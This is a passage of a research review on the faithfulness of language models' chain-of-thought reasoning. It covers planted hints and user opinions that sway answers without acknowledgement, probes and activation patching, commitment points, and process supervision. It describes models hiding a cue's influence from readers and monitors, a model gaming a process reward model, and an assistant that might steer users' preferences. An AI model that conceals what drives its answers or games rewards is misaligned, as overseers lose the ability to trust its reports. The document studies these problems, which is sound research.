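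F also overstates the influence of the cue. It counts answers that take the user's side, and each question appeared with each side as the user's preference. A model that ignored the preference and always took the same side on a question would still match the preference half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by including only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue, but the preference probably didn't cause some of the answers counted as unacknowledged influence.

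### Instructions to report a cue or ignore it

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether instructions could get eleven models to report hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. (This counts all responses, including those the hint did not change, so it isn't comparable with the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.) Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints, describe them and state whether to follow them raised the rate to 100%.

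With the instruction, 68.2% of responses to questions without hints also appeared to report a hint. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which could inflate both figures because a response saying "I notice no hints" would count as reporting one.

The effect on the answers doesn't depend on this search and is more worrying. The instruction was meant to expose the hints' influence, but it lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint by 23.7 points. Asking the model to decide whether to follow each hint may have made the hints look like legitimate evidence.

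Mehta also asked the models in a follow-up question whether they had noticed a hint. After the ordinary prompt, 99.4% of the replies were yes. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation when the model answered the follow-up, so the model could have noticed it for the first time then.

Luo and colleagues tried the opposite instruction, telling models to ignore any opinion the user expressed and decide on the evidence alone. Among answers that the opinion still changed, the share that acknowledged it fell from 22.5% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 12% to zero for Gemma-4-12B. One likely reason is that crediting the opinion would openly break the instruction, so text that complies will leave it out whether or not it still affects the answer.

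The same instruction appeared to improve Luo's other main measure, the correlation between the actual influences on an answer and those given in the explanation. It rose from 0.27 to 0.48 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.57 for Gemma, though the intervals overlap. Both results can be true if the opinion swayed fewer answers overall, but the explanations for the answers it did sway almost never mentioned it.

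In a third instruction, Gema's team told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The instruction lowered unacknowledged influence from tool outputs by 0.045 on GLM 5.2, but raised unacknowledged influence from the user's messages on all three Qwen3.5 models.

Luo and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A second model deletes from the question whatever the first explanation did not credit with influencing the answer, and the original model answers the shortened question in a new conversation. This raised the correlation to 0.87 for Qwen and 0.92 for Gemma on the questions with planted opinions, but the gains on BBQ questions were smaller and less certain. The method makes the answer fit the explanation, so it helps only if the second model correctly identifies what the explanation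 credits.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a cue. They call such reasoning incomplete, since it can still reflect much of how the model reached its answer.

They first reproduced the usual result. In their three small models, at least 80% of the answers changed by a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then ran two other tests on these supposedly unfaithful texts. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots. With the professor's hint, this changed roughly 20% to 40% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers and generally less than 20% of the other two models' answers. So a minority of the answers depended on the text.

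In the other test, researchers trained the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then asked the question again without any written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it. This standard is lenient because a text needs only one such step to count. A changed answer also shows that the model uses the information in the step, which is different from using the written step.

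Their mediation analysis, described earlier, bears more directly on causal dependence. In it, the professor's hint affected the answer both directly and through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was instead a tag in the prompt that stated the answer outright, most of the effect was usually direct. More of the effect usually came through the reasoning when the hint was a set of black squares marking the suggested option.

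Models rarely mentioned the black squares, yet the squares affected the answer largely through the reasoning text. Reasoning can therefore carry a cue's effect without mentioning the cue.

The analysis weakens the claim that such reasoning is only an afterthought, but it may overstate how much the arguments matter. Some of the texts state an answer before they end, and a model can simply copy it, as in Garcia's experiments.

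Text that plays a causal role can still be a poor account of the decision. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write three arguments for B, and those arguments then lead it to answer B. The answer depends on the text, but the text misleads readers by omitting that the model would have argued for C without the hint. For someone checking for bias, that may be the most important fact about the answer.

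### The anchor as a planted cue

The misleading number in the fjord question is also a planted cue, so researchers could use it to test the instruction to consider the opposite. They would ask the question with either a high anchor or a low one, with and without the instruction. The estimates here are invented.

| Prompt | Estimate after 2,500 | Estimate after 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2,000 | 700 | 1,300 |
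| Consider the opposite | 1,400 | 900 | 500 |

The instruction reduces the anchor's influence but doesn't remove it. The usual check, whether the model mentions the anchor, would miss the remaining gap of 500, because a model instructed to discuss the anchor will mention it in nearly every text. When the model argues against 2,500, it also gives the impression that the number no longer matters. A better check is whether the model states in its reasoning that the anchor still affects its estimate.

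The smaller gap would show that the instruction works, but not that the written arguments caused the reduction. To test whether they did, researchers could cross prompts and texts as described earlier, pasting the arguments against each anchor under the prompt without the instruction and measuring how much of the 800-point reduction remains.

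## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can look directly for post hoc reasoning in an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. They can check when the answer appears in the model's computation and whether later text changes it.

### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the answer a model is going to give, from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, record its hidden states, and train the classifier to predict the property from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If the probe predicts well on new questions, the hidden states contain information about the answer.

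The model may not use the information a probe finds in its activity. Someone might predict a student's answer from their expression, but the expression doesn't produce the answer. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, as when the classifier in *CogBias* turned out to detect the debiasing instruction. And a flexible probe might do some of the computation itself. If the activity contains a 2 and a 3, the probe could learn to add them even though the model hasn't added them.

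Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers copy activity from one run into another and see what changes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used pairs of problems like these:

- A = 2 + B and B = 1 + 3, so A is 6.
- A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 4, so A is 7.

The researchers copied the model's activity at one equation from the first run into the second. A change in the model's answer from 7 to 6 would show that the activity at that equation affected the answer.

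Many studies of timing rely mainly on the truncation test described earlier. A forced answer shows what the model would output if its reasoning stopped at the truncation point, which may differ from the answer it has already reached.

### Easy recall and graduate-level science

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: a probe, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model that read only the text and judged whether the reasoning had committed to an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

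On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves was 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science. GPT-OSS-120B showed a weaker contrast between the two question types, with average differences of 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science.

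Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal this. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

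Another example shows that an early answer can still change. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints, and the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. The probe had correctly identified the model's leading answer before that step.

For most recall questions, though, the later text made little difference to accuracy. Taking the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95% kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On the science questions, where the reasoning was useful, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens, so much of that reasoning was unnecessary too. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% respectively, presumably at other thresholds.

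Expressions of doubt partly reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These responses contained about 2 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. But such remarks did not reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's confidence.

How easy a question is depends on the model. On the same recall questions, probes could read the final answer earlier in the reasoning of larger DeepSeek-R1 models. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the finding that planted errors spread more on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

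### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence i, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it, p(i). The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

boundary = the i that maximises p(i) − p(i − 1)

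If confidence after four successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises most. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so commitment tended to come in one jump.

The tasks were logic puzzles, two sets of mathematics problems and the same graduate-level science questions. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

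They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The table shows how often the original answer survived.

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Earlier numbers clearly mattered more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers left the earlier reasoning intact when they altered the later text, so the model could still use it, but they deleted everything after the boundary when they altered the earlier text. Even with the earlier reasoning available, the model changed its answer in 28% of cases when half of the later numbers were wrong, so "epiphenomenal" is too strong a word for the later text.

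Text before the boundary mattered in every case, even when the boundary came early, because the study kept only cases in which the model got the question wrong without reasoning and in which reasoning raised its confidence in the final answer by at least 0.5. In many cases gpt-oss-20b first became confident of a different answer and then abandoned it. The boundary may often be the sentence in which the model finishes the calculation, and the text after it may be checking.

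Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on model family than on task difficulty, which seems to conflict with Boppana's results. The conflict probably arises because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed the easy cases that produced most of the contrast in *Reasoning Theater*.

### Answers that never change

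Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also forced models to answer after each sentence, but kept questions that models could answer immediately. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Results differed widely between tasks. The figures below exclude brief changes that the model soon reversed.

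| Task | Answer changed at least once | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 43.1% |
| Problems with numeric answers | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 44.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 56.6% |

The paper's title describes the choice of tools well. On numeric problems, however, the answer changed during the reasoning about three-quarters of the time.

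The last column is weaker evidence of early decisions than it looks. It apparently covers only responses in which the answer changed, because otherwise the share for choosing a tool would be close to 100%. If an answer changes once, at a random point, half of the reasoning will come after the change on average, so shares of 43–57% don't show that models decide especially early. The same is true of three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, where 32–67% of the tokens came after the last change. The middle column is better evidence, because if an answer stays the same throughout, the model could have given it without reasoning.

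A model may consider alternatives and then return to its first choice, so an unchanged answer does not rule out real deliberation. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked confidence in the final answer as well as changes of answer. They compared eight models on five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, analytical reasoning and science. Three of the models were distilled reasoning models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning.

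Distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for full reasoning models. The distilled models' confidence in their final answer also rose during reasoning, often sharply near the end. Confidence stayed mostly flat in the instruction-tuned models and in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, except on GPQA. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, showed larger shifts in confidence even when its answer stayed the same.

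Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on their reasoning, while other models often use it to justify an answer they already have. However, the 65% figure may reflect uncertain first answers more than the revision of settled ones. A first answer picked at random from four options would differ from the final answer 75% of the time, and the distilled models were much less certain at the start. Their confidence may also rise late simply because the last step often states the answer, which the model can copy.

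The study also planted cues, including a professor's opinion. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, confidence in the suggested answer rose during reasoning that never acknowledged the cue, which fits Zaman and Srivastava's results. On science questions, QwQ-32B acknowledged the cue, but its confidence was high before the reasoning began and hardly changed. Reasoning text can therefore accurately report the cause of an answer while having little influence on that answer.

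### Sums worked out along the way

The strongest evidence that models compute answers as they write comes from Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems. In one typical problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. Three worked examples in the prompt showed it how to set out the solution:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every position and layer, using 10,000 problems. They tested the probes on problems whose expressions had not appeared in training, so that the probes could not rely on memorised sums.

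Before the chain began, the best probes could identify A only 18–26% of the time across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They could identify B, which takes a single addition to compute, 29–67% of the time. During the chain, accuracy for both rose to at least 93% in every model. B became readable around when the model wrote its value, and A later, near the end. When the researchers added an irrelevant variable, the probes never identified it more than 44% of the time, so the models seem to have computed mainly what the problem required.

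A linear probe could have missed an answer that the model stored in a more complicated form, but the patching results make this less likely. Once the chain was complete, replacing activity in the original question did not change the final answer, but replacing activity in the chain did, especially near the end. If the model had relied on an answer it worked out while reading the question, the numbers in the chain should have mattered much less.

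These problems offer few shortcuts. The variables are arbitrary, so the model can't recall the answer, and the last full equation reduces the task to a single addition. The worked examples also have the same structure as the test problem. Kudo and colleagues show that a model can use a written chain to compute its answer, but their result doesn't extend to questions that a model can answer from memory.

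### Commitment in constraint puzzles

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) used puzzles in which five items each take a different value and a list of facts rules out some combinations. Several solutions remain, so the model has to settle on one. In an exploratory analysis of 24 puzzles per model, they cut the reasoning at nine points and let the model continue 16 times from each. They defined commitment as the share of continuations that ended in the original solution.

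In gpt-oss-20b, median commitment reached 90% after 80% of the reasoning. In Olmo-3.1-32B, it reached that level after 50% of the reasoning on puzzles with four solutions and 70% on puzzles with six. The corresponding figures for the small Qwen3-1.7B were 40% and 70%. Commitment rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first trial assignment, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". So in these puzzles, the choice of solution developed over much of the text.

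This behavioural measure doesn't show when an internal representation of the solution formed, but it lets the model finish reasoning instead of artificially forcing an immediate answer. Models also favour certain solutions, so they are partly committed from the start. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common one made up 58–72% of a model's valid answers.

### The mediation index

In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026), an earlier version of *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore used patching to put a single number on how much an answer depends on its chain of thought. They replaced the activity at the reasoning tokens with activity from a prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. If D is the drop from patching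 the reasoning and C is the drop in the control, both counted as zero when the probability rises, then:

mediation index = max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

With D = 0.9 and C = 0.3, the index is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The researchers define the bypass score as one minus the index. An index near 1 means that the answer depends specifically on the reasoning tokens. An index of 0 may mean either that patching the reasoning had no effect or that patching anything at all did as much damage.

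On eight short prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B's index, averaged over layers, was 0 for factual questions, between 0 and 0.125 for arithmetic and up to 0.564 for logic. In two of the arithmetic prompts, the index reached 1 in some groups of layers, so a low average doesn't rule out strong dependence in part of the network.

This is very weak evidence about language models in general. The model is tiny, the researchers wrote the reasoning themselves, and one question asks which country Paris is the capital of. The scoring may also be flawed. With the reasoning included, the model gave the correct answer, "120", a probability of less than one in a billion (a log probability of about −21). The published prompt already ends with "Final answer: 120", so perhaps the researchers measured the probability that the model would write the answer a second time.

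The paper also concludes that an answer does not reliably depend on the reasoning just because the reasoning looks clean or is openly strategic. To support this, the researchers told a model that an auditor was monitoring it and that it should reveal its strategies and any possible manipulation. The reasoning became longer, and its score for signs of manipulation rose by an average of 5.1 points on a 100-point scale, which is mostly what the prompt had requested. But they calculated the mediation index separately, on the eight prepared texts, so they never tested whether the instruction changed how much the answer depended on the reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty's experiment supports the conclusion better because they measured necessity with and without an instruction to explain why each step mattered.

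### Task, model and measure

The studies define commitment in different ways, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

| Study | Model and task | Sign of commitment | Share of reasoning after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, recall | Probe is 95% confident | 68% |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, science | Probe is 80% confident | 50% |
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4, maths, logic and science | Largest jump in confidence | 77–87% |
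| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, same tasks | Largest jump in confidence | 32–57% |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, four tasks | Last change of forced answer | 43–57% |
| Hou and Tang | gpt-oss-20b, puzzles | 90% of continuations agree | 20% |

The two rows for gpt-oss-20b show how much the method and the task can affect the result. A forced answer shows which answer is most likely at that point, but the model might still change it if allowed to continue. Hou and Tang used a stricter test, which required nearly all continuations to agree.

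The type of task explains most of the remaining conflict. When a model can recall the answer, probes find it early and the text adds little. When a problem requires several unfamiliar steps, as in Kudo's arithmetic, probes can't read the answer until the model has written most of the steps. Hard problems can show both patterns, with useful reasoning up to some point and then a long stretch of checking. Task type doesn't explain every difference between models, such as the gap between Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b.

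### Studies that gave an instruction

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary reasoning. Boppana, Scalena and Datta studied reasoning that models produced without a prescribed strategy, as did Hou and Tang when they measured commitment. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked only for standard step-by-step reasoning. Kudo's worked examples came closer to an instructed strategy because they prescribed the order of the steps.

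Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, told GPT-OSS-20B to add numbers stepwise. For 111 + 435, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed one number, for example 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match. On average, it did in 39.3% of cases. At the end, where the model only had to copy the sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original answer.

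When the model could keep writing after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of 60 hand-labelled continuations. It carried the error through to a wrong sum in two, and in the other 14 it reached the right answer by ignoring the error or working around it. In one case, an edit had changed 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, and the model subtracted 325 to get the correct total.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model relies on its written steps in normal use but stops using them when it detects an edit. To test this, they patched the altered number into different layers. The model followed it most often when they patched the middle layers, perhaps because that was too late for the model to detect the edit but early enough to affect the result. The model also followed altered numbers more often when the researchers forced it to use attention patterns from undisturbed runs. An edit can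 therefore understate how much a model normally depends on its text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the opposite error with made-up facts, such as invented family relationships, which a model can't check as easily as a sum. In their tests, editing the text changed answers more often than patching did.

Hou and Tang also tested an instructed strategy by telling models to consider the items in a given order, try each item's values in a given order and keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. They chose orders that should lead to a different solution from the one they expected the models to favour. The share of answers matching this different solution rose by 39 to 72 percentage points across three models.

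The content of this instruction clearly mattered, because the prescribed order predicted which of several correct answers the model would give. When the researchers gave a new random order with each request, the models spread their answers much more evenly over the possible solutions. Simply asking the models to choose a solution at random made almost no difference.

The models probably needed written reasoning for such a search. When they answered an ordinary version of the puzzles without it, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. That condition also limited the answer to 48 tokens and supplied its opening, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole drop. Hou and Tang did not edit the written search or patch the activity behind it. Their experiment therefore shows that the prescribed order affects the answer, but not how much of that effect passes through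 the text.

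## What the evidence means for process supervision

Hou and Tang changed how models searched by changing their instructions. Developers can also shape a model's reasoning during training by rewarding the steps it writes (process supervision) as well as, or instead of, the final answer (outcome supervision). Supporters of process supervision hope that it will improve answers and that those answers will come from reasoning people have read and approved. The second hope requires the answer to depend on the approved text, but this dependence is often weak when the question is easy for the model.

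### From human labels to automatic ones

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. The researchers trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and the researchers picked one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model.

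Of the two reward models, the outcome-trained one learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The process-trained one learned from people who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and steps from the mistake onward counted as incorrect.

The researchers also measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. In one example, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but in between it wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day".

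| What the model learned from | How the researchers picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own correct answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
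| Human solutions, then its own correct answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |

Step-by-step training had little effect on the answers but a large effect on the written steps. The trace error rates are imprecise because raters often disagreed about what counts as a mistake. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The last row shows that rewarding answers doesn't necessarily worsen the steps of a model that has already learned to write good ones.

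The outcome-trained reward model matched the human labels on 85% of steps but matched its own training labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may hold only in mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to correct answers. They also warn that written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the network, so a low trace error shows only that the text is sound.

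In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to competition mathematics, using 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems, and process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision. The work popularized process reward models, but few developers can afford so many labels.

Most later work produces the labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method: a model continues many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Some newer process reward models also write a critique of each step before judging it. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends this approach to reasoning that draws on retrieved documents.

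The share of continuations that reach the right answer is an imperfect measure of whether a step is true. In Jia and Mu's experiments, Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer after only about 4% of the errors planted in school mathematics solutions, so labels based on its continuations would approve nearly all of those false steps. The method works better on problems near the limit of the model's ability, where errors tend to carry through to the final answer.

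### Two models with the same reward

Suppose a family buys five tickets at £8 each and has a £10 voucher. Two models write the same solution: 5 × 8 = 40, 40 − 10 = 30, so the family pays £30. Model A gets its answer by reading the 40 in its own text and subtracting 10. Model B works out 30 while reading the question, and writes the steps only because training rewarded such steps.

Let the reward be half for the steps and half for the answer:

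R = ½ × (share of steps that are correct) + ½ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)

| | Correct steps | Answer | Reward | Answer if someone changes 40 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 2 | £30 | 1 | £40 |
| Model B | 2 of 2 | £30 | 1 | £30 |

Any reward computed from the question, the text and the answer must be the same for both models, because all three are the same. Changing the weights or using a better judge of steps therefore doesn't help. The models differ only in the last column, and filling in that column requires someone to intervene in the text.

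Instructed strategies have the same problem. A trainer could reward a model for listing reasons why 2,500 fjords might be too many and for giving an accurate estimate. A model that had memorised the number of fjords in Norway and then added reasons would get the full reward.

The equality holds for this one problem, but training covers many. On a problem with ten unfamiliar steps, Model B may be unable to find the answer while reading the problem. It will then either get the answer wrong or start using the text it writes. Rewarding correct answers to hard problems therefore puts some indirect pressure on models to use what they write. Easy problems don't create this pressure, so a model may behave like Model A on hard problems and like Model B on easy ones.

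### The advantage of a step

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a careful reader can identify the steps an answer depends on, even if the reward can't be used to do so. They measured how much each step changed a model's chances of reaching its final answer, then asked other models to pick out the steps that mattered.

Their measure comes from reinforcement learning. Let s be the question together with the reasoning so far, and a the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, will end with the answer it originally gave. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the step is in place. The advantage of the step is the difference:

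A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

These probabilities can't be read directly from the model, so Du and colleagues estimated them by having it continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at step 220 that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. The probability of its eventual answer, which was correct, did not change. At step 305 it made a similar remark, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

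With fifty continuations per estimate, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true probability is one half, so noise in a single comparison could easily look like the effect of an important step. Du's team therefore looked for lasting shifts across many neighbouring steps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1.

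One study tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on problems from six mathematics benchmarks. Consequential steps made up only about 2% of the steps written by the smallest model with its reasoning mode off, and less with it on. Nearly all responses to the hardest competition problems contained at least one consequential step, but fewer responses to easier problems did.

Next, four language models with up to 32 billion parameters tried to identify these steps from the text. The researchers also trained versions of the same four models, called critics, on measured examples. The scores below show how well each ranking put the consequential steps at the top. A perfect ranking would score 1, but the labels are estimates, so the last row shows the score a perfect judge could expect.

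| Ranking | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Ceiling set by noise in the labels | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

Without training, even the best judge scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped a lot with incorrect responses, but part of that improvement may come from the fact that the consequential step in those responses is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to find. In correct responses, even among the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5%, only 8–16% were consequential.

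A stronger judge might do better, although the largest critic was no better than the smallest. There is probably a limit to how well any judge can do from the text alone, because whether a step matters depends on the model that wrote it as well as on the words. The same hint may help a weak model reach the answer but make no difference to a strong one.

### What a low advantage means

A large advantage is good evidence that the text affects the answer, because the two sets of continuations differ only in whether the step is present. A small advantage is much harder to interpret. In the ticket example, if both models solve such problems almost every time, V is close to 1 before either model writes anything, so no step can raise it much. The line 5 × 8 = 40 then has an advantage of about zero for both models, even though Model A needs it and Model B doesn't.

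Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be necessary for the right result yet have no advantage. In their example from logic, a step evaluates part of a longer expression, but a capable model would have written an equivalent step anyway. They consider the lack of advantage desirable because such a step adds nothing to what one could already predict.

They interpret another result less carefully. When they switched on the smallest model's reasoning mode, the share of responses with a good chance of success from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. But V at the start only measures the share of complete responses, reasoning included, that end correctly. A high value means the model usually solves the problem when it is free to reason. It doesn't show whether the model could have solved it without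 reasoning.

The same caution applies to their test with planted cues. They gave the smallest model 100 anecdotes whose narrator most readers had judged to be in the wrong, with or without a cue suggesting the opposite. A consequential step appeared in 58% of responses without the cue and 15% with it. The cue seems to have made the verdict nearly certain at the outset, so later steps had little left to change. Only an edit or an intervention inside the model could show whether the model still needed some of those steps.

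### A step can be correct and not matter

Process reward models are mostly meant to score whether a step is correct, and Du's result doesn't show that they do this badly. A step's correctness is separate from its importance, and all four combinations occur. Finding the wrong sign in point A was correct and important. Restating the question is correct and usually unimportant. A slip that the model carries through to a wrong answer is incorrect and important. In the example from Barez and colleagues, the model miscalculated the third side of a triangle as 16 cm but then added 13 cm regardless, so the step was incorrect and unimportant.

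Some labelling schemes are designed to account for importance. *VersaPRM* (2025) reserves its top label, "GOOD", for steps that are correct, easy to verify and insightful, and labels correct but redundant steps "OK". This is sensible if the aim is to teach a model not to ramble. But the labels still come from reading the text, and Du's critics show that the text of a correct solution reveals little about which steps changed its course.

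Labels made by counting successful continuations mix the two properties differently, because they reflect what happens after a step. They also tend to be noisy. Du and colleagues point out that Math-Shepherd, an influential early method, used eight continuations per step and generated them with a different model from the one that wrote the solution. With eight continuations, a step whose true success rate is 50% will score between 25% and 75% about 93% of the time.

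If process supervision rewards every correct step, a model can increase its reward by writing more correct steps, whether or not they help it reach the answer.

### Better learning without proof of cause

Process supervision could still be worth having even if all it did was help models learn. For example, it can address the lack of feedback on hard problems. A common training method, GRPO, samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every solution is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that this happened on 45.6% of problems in a standard training set when training started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

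Rewarding the steps, the obvious remedy, can go badly wrong. When the researchers replaced the outcome reward with the product of all the step scores, the small model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary outcome supervision. The model had learned to score well with the process reward model used in training, which gave its solutions to a set of hard problems an average of 0.51, while another process reward model gave them only 0.03. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to the process reward model being itself a learned model, which another model can learn to exploit.

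VeriGate uses step scores only when every sampled solution is wrong, and otherwise uses the outcome reward. With this method, accuracy was 72.1% on GSM8K and rose from 15.1% to 27.7% on a set of harder competition problems. The paper reports average improvements of about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures average the relative gains on six benchmarks, which gives great weight to benchmarks with low initial accuracy. For the larger model, one extra problem solved out of 30 counts as a gain of 50%. In percentage points, the average gains are about 3.0 for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. Step feedback therefore helped, but mostly as a supplement to the outcome reward.

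Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report a bigger benefit for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Rewarding the share of steps that matched a reference solution led to 63.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 53.8% for rewarding the answer. However, the "process-only" reward also partly rewards correct answers, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer.

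The abstract also says that process supervision made the reasoning more valid, but the paper's results suggest the opposite. On 45 questions, 22% of the traces from the process-only model were valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 56% before any training. The process-only model's traces also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by about 6.5 steps on average, despite a penalty for excessive length. A mixture of 90% process and 10% outcome reward did much better, with 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid traces. So even within one experiment, better answers and approved reasoning don't always go together.

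Uesato and colleagues also argue for process supervision of agents that act in the world. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward from later changes in its users' preferences. It matters less here whether the model uses its stated reasoning, because sending an email or deleting a file has consequences whatever led the model to do it.

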